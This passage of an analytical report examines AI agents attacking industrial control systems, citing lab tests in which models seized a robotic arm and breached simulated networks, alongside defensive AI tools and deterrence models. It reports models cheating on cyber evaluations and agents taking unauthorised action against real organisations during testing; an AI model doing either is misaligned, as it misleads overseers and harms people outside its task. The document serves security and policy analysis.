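The authorised body also has to reach the agent while it is still active or guess where it will go next. That would be hard in the fastest ARTEX intrusions, or at the smaller Polish heat plant, where staff didn't realise they were under attack. If the vendor still had its logs, a victim might be able to search them later for unusual text that the agent had already read, such as a distinctive file name. The credentials that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face worked in much the same way.

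The proposal also relies on honest vendors that keep logs and answer requests. A vendor in a country that sponsored the attack might refuse, or warn the attacker. The proposal doesn't cover agents that run entirely on the operator's own machines, so a capable attacker with good hardware can avoid it.

Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be stolen. The match would reveal a sponsor, such as Ivan in Lin's story, only if someone had mentioned him to the model.

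## Laboratory tests of AI agents on industrial networks

There is no public record of an AI agent tampering with a real control system, so laboratory tests are the best evidence of whether one could. In October 2026, AI models met every goal that the American contractor Booz Allen set them in a mock factory. The same month, the security company Frenos reported that three of the ten models it tested could usually plan an attack on industrial equipment. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute described a model that broke into a hardened company network for a median cost of $168. These results show that AI has made some stages of an attack fast and cheap, but none of the tests measured lasting damage to a working plant.

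### A mock factory in Virginia

Booz Allen built its testbed in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026), the testbed contained hundreds of office and operational technology (OT) devices, arranged in layers as in a working factory. It included real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robotic arm, and the software that operators use to supervise a plant.

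The models met all eight objectives the company set. They mapped the network, wrote working attack code and got into the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

In one run reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend describes the starting point as a compromise of the perimeter, so this time excludes choosing a factory and looking for a way in, which can take a real attacker much longer.

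Booz Allen told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action. This rule was for safety and gave them no technical help, so a real attacker could do without it.

The factory's firewalls, barriers between parts of the network and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in another run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found ways around such obstacles. When one model's first attempt to change the operators' screens did nothing, it worked out why and eventually took over the display. By contrast, the attackers' automated tools at the Polish wind and solar farms stopped attacking a group of devices after one failure.

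An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and Pogorelec thinks 16 minutes leaves a person almost no time to step in. That is probably too little time to keep an intruder out of the control zone. Staff might still have time to limit the damage, depending on whether they can run the plant by hand and what the intruder does next.

The "eight out of eight" result is less conclusive than it sounds. It counts objectives but not the attempts each one took, and Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the factory. The models relied mostly on the devices' ordinary functions and on default passwords. Many real plants have the same weaknesses, but in the Monterrey intrusion, sensible passwords were enough to keep Claude out of the control systems.

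The test is stronger evidence about speed. According to Pogorelec, a single run combined research, coding and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists days. A human team working on the same testbed would have been a firmer comparison, but even if the estimate is several times too high, the time saved is large.

An earlier Booz Allen study suggests that attackers may not need the best model. The company tested 18 models on breaking into an ordinary network with no industrial equipment. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished at first, but that adding a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it on task, closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

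This matters for tracing attacks as well as their cost. If a good harness can make up for a weaker model, an attacker has less reason to use a commercial service that keeps records. But the result comes from one ordinary network, and a harness may not supply knowledge of turbines or water treatment that a model lacks.

### Ten models plan an attack

Frenos tested a narrower ability by giving ten models information about possible industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asking them to work out the steps to a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

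The results varied enormously, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*:

| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Best three models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, which makes it hard to interpret the spread in their results, especially why three supposedly leading models did worse than one anyone can download. They may have been worse at planning, or they may have refused some of the requests, as commercial models did when Hugging Face tried to analyse its break-in. It would help to know which, because an attacker might get around a refusal but could not get an answer the model is unable to produce.

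The 36.2 percent success rate may be the most important number for attribution, because no provider would have a record of the planning if the attacker ran the model privately. Planning is also easy to repeat. If attempts were independent, three tries would produce at least one good plan about 74 percent of the time. The attacker would still have to recognise which plan was good, and a novice might not be able to.

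A plan on paper also avoids most of what can go wrong in an attack. The information about the target may be out of date. A device may not respond as its manual describes, and staff may notice something and disconnect it. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is only about 60 percent:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

These figures are invented, and an agent that can adapt after a failure will do better than calculated. But adapting is a separate ability that a planning test does not measure, although the Booz Allen test did.

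Frenos also gave the models information that a real attacker has to find. Before causing its first blackout, Sandworm spent 14 months learning to run the control systems it had reached. A model that can plan well once it has the facts it needs shortens the last part of that work. It might also help gather those facts. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, thinks AI could patiently map a network from inside, and Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told reporters that agents can already do reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts. Neither claim is based on the planning results.

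However, Thomas said the harness in the Frenos study was relatively simple and that a better one could have improved the scores. The study may therefore underestimate the models' ability to plan, and it provides little evidence about what they could carry out.

Bad plans can also do harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. If more people try plans they don't understand, some will cause accidents.

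### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, has published results on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. Its control-system range is Cooling Tower. The Zero Energy range has no industrial equipment, despite its name.

| Range | What it simulates | Control systems | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
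| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | No | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Yes | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planned way in | No | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs |

The institute first used The Last Ones and Cooling Tower to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Its paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that each doubling of the computing power a model could use during the attack brought roughly the same additional progress. The researchers saw no plateau. A model can therefore score low because the testers limited its computing power, even if it could have gone further with more.

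None of those seven models completed Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so. That version also appears to be the latest model with a public result on that range.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The successes do show that a model could complete the whole simulated attack. Newer models would probably do better, given how quickly models have improved at attacking office networks, but the institute's public results don't show by how much.

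That improvement is clearest on Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Experts worked on it for five months with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had considered likely threats and had its security design reviewed.

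The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, never succeeded. The successful models worked without human help and found routes that the institute's staff had not deliberately put there. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

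The test favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. For these reasons, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the result doesn't mean that someone with the public version could break into a real company. The result still shows a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve the range even with its safeguards off.

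The missing defenders matter a great deal for sabotage. On its earlier ranges, the AI Security Institute did not penalise models for setting off alerts, so the tests did not reward stealth. An intruder who needs weeks inside a power company to learn how its equipment works has to stay hidden the whole time, while one stealing a file may not mind being noticed an hour later. A five-hour run against an unwatched network doesn't test whether a model can stay hidden for weeks.

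Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same generation of models, found more mixed results in attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. It solved none in the highest category, "Elite". These were not industrial targets either, but the results are a reason not to assume that a perfect score on Zero Energy predicts success against every well-defended network.

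For a power company, Zero Energy is mainly a warning about the office network. Sandworm needed about five months to get from Ukrainian companies' office networks to their control systems. A model that can cross an unfamiliar company network in hours could greatly shorten that stage. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems sensible even if a real network would take longer to cross.

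In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities, so testers have to check how a model got its result before counting it as a success. The institute later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. As in the Hugging Face break-in, a victim's investigators could have searched for a hostile sponsor when there was none.

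### Does AI know how to break the machinery?

Attackers who reach machinery often do little with it. Kaspersky researchers reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and wrote that many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems appear "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security, reporting on the review, argues that the deciding factor is whether attackers understand the machinery well enough to break it.

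Its best example is an attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder made the refrigeration system destroy its own compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system and had to rework all of it because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals. Profero, the company that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a persona of the Iranian unit Shahid Kaveh. The intruder evidently knew which changes to the settings would destroy the compressors, while many others could have changed a setting without knowing that.

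ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is at the other extreme. The security company Darktrace found that a programming error made it delete itself before doing anything. The part meant to interfere with the water was also unfinished. ZionSiphon is a weak example of attackers not knowing the machinery, although Help Net Security treats it as another one. Darktrace thought a working version could have done real damage, so its developers seem to have had some idea of what would be harmful. They failed at programming, and current models are very good at finding programming errors. If ZionSiphon is typical of clumsy attacks, AI may make some of them dangerous by fixing their code, without teaching the attackers how a water plant works.

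Some attackers also do little because their aims are limited. Cato Networks, a security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial equipment between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change data came from a single machine. The people running the other machines may not have known what to change, or they may have been researchers, spies or criminals who didn't want to change anything.

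Whether the laboratory tests undermine the knowledge barrier depends on what kind of knowledge an attack needs. Part of that knowledge is how to recognise equipment and get it to respond. The Booz Allen models could do both, and one also recognised that a protective device was critical to safety. AI systems could do some of this earlier. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's AI solved 32 of 34 challenges in an industrial security contest that Dragos held in 2025. This is the developer's own account, and contest puzzles are designed to be solvable, but the result is consistent with the later ones.

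An attacker who wants to cause lasting damage also has to know how the physical process behaves. Much of this is general engineering knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, so models that can solve open problems in mathematics will probably learn it. The rest is specific to the site, such as which pump has a spare, what the safety system will do, and how quickly the night shift can switch to manual control. A model has to find this out by examining the plant or getting the information from someone who works there.

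No published result tests this second kind of knowledge well. Moving a robotic arm demonstrates control over it, but a factory can usually recover from an arm in the wrong position. Frenos supplied information about the targets. Cooling Tower comes closest because it simulates a whole attack on a control system, but its designers planned a seven-step route. A real plant has no planned route, and the attacker may not know what a successful last step looks like.

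Claude only recognised a gateway in Monterrey, so Help Net Security goes too far in suggesting that it supplied exactly what had been missing there. Kaspersky sees industrial companies putting their OT problems to public AI models and expects attackers to benefit eventually from the knowledge that builds up there. The risk depends partly on whether providers train new models on their customers' conversations, and on how much detail about individual plants those models retain.

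The need for site-specific knowledge protects some targets much more than others. A large power station is likely to have its own layout and history, but shops' refrigeration systems are often much alike, and so are small wind and solar farms. So even if attackers learn from AI only how such systems work in general, that could be enough to attack many small targets at once.

Attackers can cause much disruption without destroying anything. Pogorelec reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Attackers who don't understand the machinery may still find it hard to wreck a turbine deliberately, but their ignorance is less of an obstacle to stopping one.

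### What has become cheap

The most reliable cost estimate is for getting through an office network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 is tiny compared with the wages of a hacking team. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded against real companies, an attacker would still pay only about $1,700 per success. The attacker's bigger problem would be that the other nine companies might notice the attempt and investigate.

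But an ordinary attacker can't yet buy the same service for $168. The institute used a model without its cyber safeguards, whereas customers get a model that is supposed to refuse, from a company that can keep records. An attacker with stolen access could hide their identity but would still face the safeguards. To avoid both the safeguards and the company's records, an attacker needs an open-weight model that is capable enough.

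In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive by about the middle of 2027. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict future gaps. It also measured the gap on short tasks, where a model has fewer chances to go wrong than in a long attack.

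Attackers with one of the better models can now also write a plan cheaply, although Frenos measured success rates, not prices. Booz Allen measured the time to reach a control zone, but not the cost for an attacker who has to find a factory first. For Cooling Tower, an attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt would need a little over three attempts on average, if a failure didn't alert anyone or change the target.

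None of the testers estimated the cost of doing lasting damage, staying hidden for months or obtaining information about a particular plant, which were large parts of the effort behind the Ukrainian blackouts. They also didn't try to trace an attack from the network back to the person who had set the goal, so the tests provide no evidence on whether attacks by AI agents are harder to trace.

Some of the testers profit from concern about AI attacks. Booz Allen published its ranking of models together with a new product, Vellox Labs Guile, which ExecutiveBiz describes as steering attacking agents away from real systems. The company also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show that they are ready for attacks using AI. If governments set them, many operators would need the kind of help it sells. Frenos is also a security company, and security companies employ several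 experts who told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that AI makes industrial systems easier to attack.

A commercial interest is more likely to affect which objectives a company chooses, how well it defends the testbed and which run it headlines than to make its findings false. Frenos reported a 5.2 percent success rate alongside the alarming ones, and the AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell security products, also found that models had improved very quickly. The 16-minute run probably happened, but it is one run in a factory that Booz Allen built. A utility deciding how much to spend on defences would learn more from the median time, the number of failures and a repeat of the test by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

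## AI in the defence of industrial systems

Defenders can use AI to look for weak points in a plant, watch for odd behaviour, rehearse attacks, repair software, block intruders and suggest who was behind an attack. In the most relevant test, researchers used AI to rebuild a complex attack on a simulated water plant in about three hours, a job that usually takes weeks. AI has also found thousands of serious software flaws. But repairing equipment that runs day and night is still slow, and most utilities have little money or staff for it.

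### Exposed equipment and abnormal behaviour

Defence usually starts with a list of the devices on the network, including which ones outsiders can reach, because a company can't protect a controller it has forgotten about. Ordinary software can do much of this work. The attackers who hit French shops in October 2026 found their targets with a scanning tool, and the owners could have found the equipment the same way.

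AI may help more with the next step, reading old code and settings for mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, the company offered up to $1 million in free credits after attacks on American water systems, and defenders used its models to review code and configurations, check their findings and develop fixes. This is the seller's own account and doesn't show how much safer the water systems became.

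Models meant to detect tampering learn how an industrial process normally behaves and raise an alarm when the readings stop fitting together. For example, when a pump runs, the tank it feeds should fill at a certain rate. Predictive models usually work close to the machinery, and some newer controllers run small ones themselves, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Large language models usually stay in the business network and work on data exported from the plant. The document reports no measurements of how well any of these models catch intruders.

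Operators should know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. Suppose a detector checks one pump every minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks. It will make 525,600 checks a year and raise about 53 false alarms, or about one a week. If someone tampers with the pump once in ten years, staff will see more than 500 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably assume that the real one is false too.

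Even a correct alarm may not reveal an attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant noticed at once that the turbine had stopped, but they blamed a contractor. A detector would have helped them only if it had also pointed to the intruder in the network.

### Rehearsing an attack on a copy of a plant

Defenders often receive only a written description of an attack that happened elsewhere. To test whether their own protections would work against it, they have to rebuild the attack and run it on a copy of their systems. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) estimates that this usually takes weeks and tens of thousands of dollars.

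The laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, built an AI agent called ALOHA on Claude to do most of this work. A person describes the attack in plain English, and the agent reconstructs it and launches it against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders then improve their protections and run the attack again.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers used ALOHA to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. The laboratory's announcement gives three hours as the time needed to defend the plant, but Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives it only as the time taken to reconstruct the attack. Anthropic's narrower version is more plausible, because a real plant would still have to design, test and install better protections. The laboratory estimates that the work would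 otherwise take weeks, but neither account mentions a human team rebuilding the same attack.

The saving is probably real, though, and newer models may do better than the one tested, Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old. Cheaper rehearsals could also make companies more willing to share them. The laboratory points out that a company that has paid a lot to rebuild an attack has little reason to give the result to others who might face it.

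A small waterworks has no copy of its plant on which to test attacks, so it would need to use someone else's, and a simulation of a different plant might not reveal the waterworks' own critical weakness. Loc Truong, who led the work on ALOHA, wants people to test it on other kinds of systems next.

Because ALOHA turns a description into a working attack, it could also help attackers. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the researchers hope to make it open source eventually. The developer of ARTEX released it for testing defences too, and attackers were using it within weeks. The laboratory might do better to share ALOHA only with vetted utilities, at least at first.

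### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI has produced its largest defensive results in ordinary software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that the participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The project started with about 50 participants, and in June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 more, including power and water companies.

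By then, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, Anthropic found it harder to disclose flaws, verify them and install the fixes than to find the flaws in the first place. Four months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This is a useful admission from a company that sells the models, and a count of 10,000 flaws is little evidence of safety if most of them are still there.

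AI can also add to the backlog of reports that software maintainers have to review. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner checks open-source software for free and sends maintainers its findings with suggested fixes. Nobody at Anthropic reviews the reports first, so some may be wrong, and the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, have to work out which.

Installing a fix is hardest in a plant, where known flaws can stay open for years because operators can't stop the equipment, as *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) notes. Even if a model writes a fix in an hour, operators still have to wait for the next maintenance shutdown to install it.

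### Automatic blocking and why it starts small

An AI model in Booz Allen's mock factory reached the control zone in 16 minutes, which leaves staff almost no time to react. That is a good reason to let software block an intruder without human approval, but the software could shut off something the plant needs.

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) studies autonomous cyber defence in a simulated network. An attacking agent tries to take over machines and disrupt services, while a defending agent removes malware, sets up decoys or restores machines to a clean state. Restoring a machine interrupts its service for one turn. The defender loses one point each time it restores a machine and ten points for each turn in which the attacker causes a disruption.

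A defender trained on these numbers learns that it is worth restoring several machines to prevent one disruption. But someone had to choose the numbers, and a hospital's power supply would need different ones from a car park's lighting. The right choice may also change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore leave the trained agent as it is and mix its decisions with those of a second policy that reflects the operators' priorities:

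π = (1 − α) × π(trained) + α × π(priorities)

Here π is the probability of choosing each action. When α is 0, the trained agent decides alone, and when α is 1, only the operators' priorities count. An adaptive version switches between the two as the attack unfolds. The researchers report that, on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, it protected these priorities much better while still defending the network well. Building the priorities into the training instead failed on the larger networks.

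The simulation does not model physical equipment such as boilers or turbines. Restoring a simulated server interrupts its service for one turn, while a power station may need hours to restart and can be damaged by a sudden stop. CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

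Ranking actions by how easily staff can undo them is a sensible way to decide which to automate first. Suppose an alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real, and acting on a real one would prevent $1 million in damage. Acting then saves $50,000 on average. If the action is to cut a contractor's remote connection, and a mistake costs $500 before someone reconnects it, mistakes cost an average of $475 per alarm. If the action is to stop the whole process, and a mistake costs $200,000 in lost production, the average is $190,000. With these invented numbers, the software should cut the connection by itself but ask a person before stopping the process.

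Attackers can also exploit automatic defences. The agencies note that someone could manipulate an AI system's data or instructions to produce a wrong result. An intruder who couldn't stop a turbine directly might be able to make the defensive software stop it, and the company's records would show that its security system had caused the outage.

### A system that suggests who did it

Investigators often identify attackers by comparing an attack with earlier ones, and a language model can search through old cases much faster than a person. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that does this.

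AURA is a system that uses AI agents to identify the group most likely to be behind a cyberattack. Its database contains 2,199 of the 2,229 published reports on hacking campaigns collected for it from companies such as Google, CrowdStrike and Kaspersky. When an analyst enters the details of a new attack, such as its malware, methods, internet addresses and timing, AURA retrieves the most similar passages from these reports. One agent rewrites unclear questions, another checks whether the passages are relevant, and a third names the most likely group and explains why.

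The researchers kept the other 30 reports for testing. These were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The researchers also switched off AURA's web search. The table gives the results for the two best models.

| Model | Right group, first choice | Right group, first two choices | Right country, first choice | Right country, first two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
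| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

A score of 63 percent is impressive with more than 150 groups to choose from, but it represents 19 cases out of 30, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 78 percent. Rani and Shukla also scored generously, counting an answer as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts, so an analyst who asked once might do worse. Both models are old, and a current one would probably score higher.

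When AURA named the wrong group, it often chose another from the same country. It attributed one campaign by Russia's APT28 to APT29, and one by North Korea's Lazarus Group to Kimsuky. Investigators of the Polish energy attack similarly agreed on Russia but not on which Russian group. A tool like this may be accurate enough to suggest which government to investigate, but not to decide whom to charge.

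The test left out much of the hard work because human investigators had already collected the evidence AURA received and decided what mattered. That evidence came from finished reports, as did the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with security companies, which can be wrong. If a false flag had misled a company, AURA would have been marked correct for repeating the mistake.

AURA also gives no measure of its confidence. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o rate the explanations, which scored 8.87 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. But a fluent explanation can support a wrong answer, as the one for Kimsuky did, and might persuade a tired analyst.

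AURA's greatest weakness in attributing attacks on infrastructure is its dependence on past cases. Few groups have sabotaged machinery, and Rani and Shukla did not test AURA separately on such attacks. Dragos found no match for the intruder in Monterrey, who used tools that Claude had written. A larger database would not have helped if that person had never appeared in a report, and AURA might have named the most similar known group. In Poland, a system that gave much weight to past sabotage would probably have pointed to Sandworm, because nobody had publicly tied Berserk Bear to a destructive attack. An analyst could still use AURA to draw up a list of suspects quickly, provided the list allows for an attacker not seen before.

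### Why plants are slow to adopt AI

CISA and its partners note that many plants rely on older devices that don't record data in a standard form, so an AI model used to defend them may have little data to learn from. Some controllers have to respond faster than an AI system can. A model may also become less accurate when the plant changes how it works, and if it makes a mistake, engineers may not be able to find out why.

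AI can also create new openings for attackers. Some industrial products with built-in AI need an internet connection, which exposes equipment that used to be isolated. To avoid this, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access to the plant.

Training a model on a plant's data brings another risk, because network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information can help an attacker turn a break-in into physical damage. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm spent months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks, learning how they worked. A company that gathers such information in one place for a defensive AI may save an intruder much of that time. The agencies advise companies to control where the data is stored and who can see it.

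They also worry that staff will forget how to run the plant without AI, and recommend regular training and a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. Ukraine's blackouts lasted hours rather than days because operators still knew how to work the grid by hand. A utility that uses AI to improve detection but lets those skills fade might recover more slowly from an attack that goes undetected.

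Many utilities never get to weigh these risks. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) told Congress in August that water utilities were "historically under-resourced" compared with other infrastructure. A small town's waterworks may have no security specialist to install an AI system, let alone judge its alarms.

### Help for small utilities in autumn 2026

Three programmes launched within two months are meant to fill this gap in the United States. They began after a wave of attacks on more than 100 American water systems.

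| Programme | What it offers | Who receives it | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: Project Watershed 250 | Free security and AI tools, assessments and help with repairs | Water utilities in Texas | No figure announced |
| Anthropic: Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | AI models, on-site engineers and threat research | Companies that protect infrastructure | Unclear who pays for computing |
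| Accenture, Dragos and SANS: Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Monitoring software, hardware, installation and training | Up to 500 small utilities | About $10 million in money and services |

The White House announced its pilot on 31 August. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies that are providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, and says the pilot will last six months, while Cybersecurity Dive says 60 days. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, so the pilot can probably reach only some of them in either period. Officials want to use what they learn in other states.

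Anthropic's programme, announced on 8 October, works through 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This makes sense because these companies already know the equipment and have their customers' trust, but a small utility that can't afford such a company's services may not benefit. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, adds that it is unclear whether the partners get the models free, or how they will test repairs without disrupting services.

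Accenture says that American water, electricity and gas utilities can apply to the foundation if they have less than $100 million in annual revenue, which covers more than 97 percent of them, or over 50,000 organisations. The first phase would reach at most 1 percent of those, at an average of $20,000 each. At that rate, helping all of them would cost about $1 billion.

Much of the $10 million consists of the founders' own products and services. CyberScoop reports that Accenture is also buying a majority of Dragos for $3.25 billion, so Accenture would profit if utilities that start with free software later pay for it. The help may still be valuable, especially the hardware and training, which software donations often leave out. Dragos takes part in all three programmes, so the programmes may compete for some of the same specialists.

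Anthropic's June programme offers smaller state, local and tribal governments up to $100,000 each in credits for Claude, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives water systems, electricity providers and others access to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Credits are useful to an organisation with someone who can use them, but a waterworks with two employees may benefit more from an engineer who visits for a day to disconnect the exposed controllers and change the default passwords.

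### Does AI favour the defender?

Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model their source code and network plans, which an outsider has to steal or guess. Companies such as Anthropic have let selected defenders use their strongest models first. A single fix can also protect everyone who uses the same product.

The usual objection is that defenders have to fix everything while attackers need only one weakness. Suppose a company has 50 weaknesses and a 95 percent chance of fixing each in time. The chance that at least one remains is:

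1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So even a company with a very good repair record is open to a break-in. But an intruder who wants to damage machinery has to do much more after getting in, which gives the defenders several chances too. If there are five further stages, and the defenders have a 20 percent chance of catching the intruder at each, the intruder gets through all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The objection is strongest for equipment like the French refrigerators, where one exposed controller was enough.

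The time needed to repair flaws is a bigger problem. Suppose attackers and the manufacturer learn of a flaw on the same day. Without AI, attackers need 60 days to exploit it, and the manufacturer needs 30 days to write a fix. An office that installs the fix a week later, on day 37, is safe, but a plant that waits for its yearly shutdown on day 365 is exposed for 305 days.

Now suppose AI cuts the time that the attackers and the manufacturer each need to one day. The office is exposed for a week, but it can avoid most of that exposure by installing updates faster. The plant still waits until day 365, so it is exposed for 364 days and gains nothing from the manufacturer working 30 times faster.

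These numbers are invented, but they match what people who work on the problem describe. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* that owners often leave infrastructure without updates for years because its parts have to keep working together and a failure could spread. He considers this very hard to change. Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that society connected its power grids and water systems for efficiency and put off addressing the security risks. Anthropic itself said when it launched its programme that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

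AI therefore probably favours attackers for now, at least in breaking into old industrial equipment. The advantage is smaller where owners can protect a device without repairing it, by disconnecting it from the internet, putting a barrier in front of it or setting a proper password. They can often do this without stopping the plant. A password kept Claude out of the control systems in Monterrey, and an independent thermometer saved the French blood service's stocks. AI can help find where such protection is needed, but people still have to install it, and tens of thousands of American utilities lack the staff to do so.

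## Whether threats of punishment still deter

Plants will keep running old, vulnerable equipment for years, so governments also try to protect it by threatening to punish anyone who attacks it. AI can weaken these threats because it makes attacks cheaper and may make attackers harder to identify.

### The attacker's calculation

In a simple model, an attack is worthwhile when:

sB − K > pC

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what the attacker gains if it does, and K is what the attacker spends on the attack. The chance that a government names and punishes the attacker is p, and C is what the attacker loses from that punishment.

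Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of success, a benefit of 10 if it succeeds, and a cost of 2. The attacker's expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. If the chance of punishment is 40 percent and the penalty is 4, the expected penalty is 1.6, which is more than the expected gain, so a rational attacker does nothing.

Now suppose an AI agent does most of the work and the cost falls to 0.2. With the same defences and penalty, the expected gain rises to 2.8 and the attack becomes worthwhile. To deter it again, the government would have to raise the chance of punishment above 70 percent, or defenders would have to cut the chance of success below 18 percent.

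The chance of punishment is the chance that investigators name the attacker times the chance that a government then acts. A 40 percent chance of punishment could be an 80 percent chance of naming times a 50 percent chance of acting. If AI removes enough clues to halve the chance of naming, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, and even the original, expensive attack is worthwhile. Better attribution alone can't deter the cheap attack, because even if investigators named every attacker, the chance of punishment would be only 50 percent. Governments would also have to act more often.

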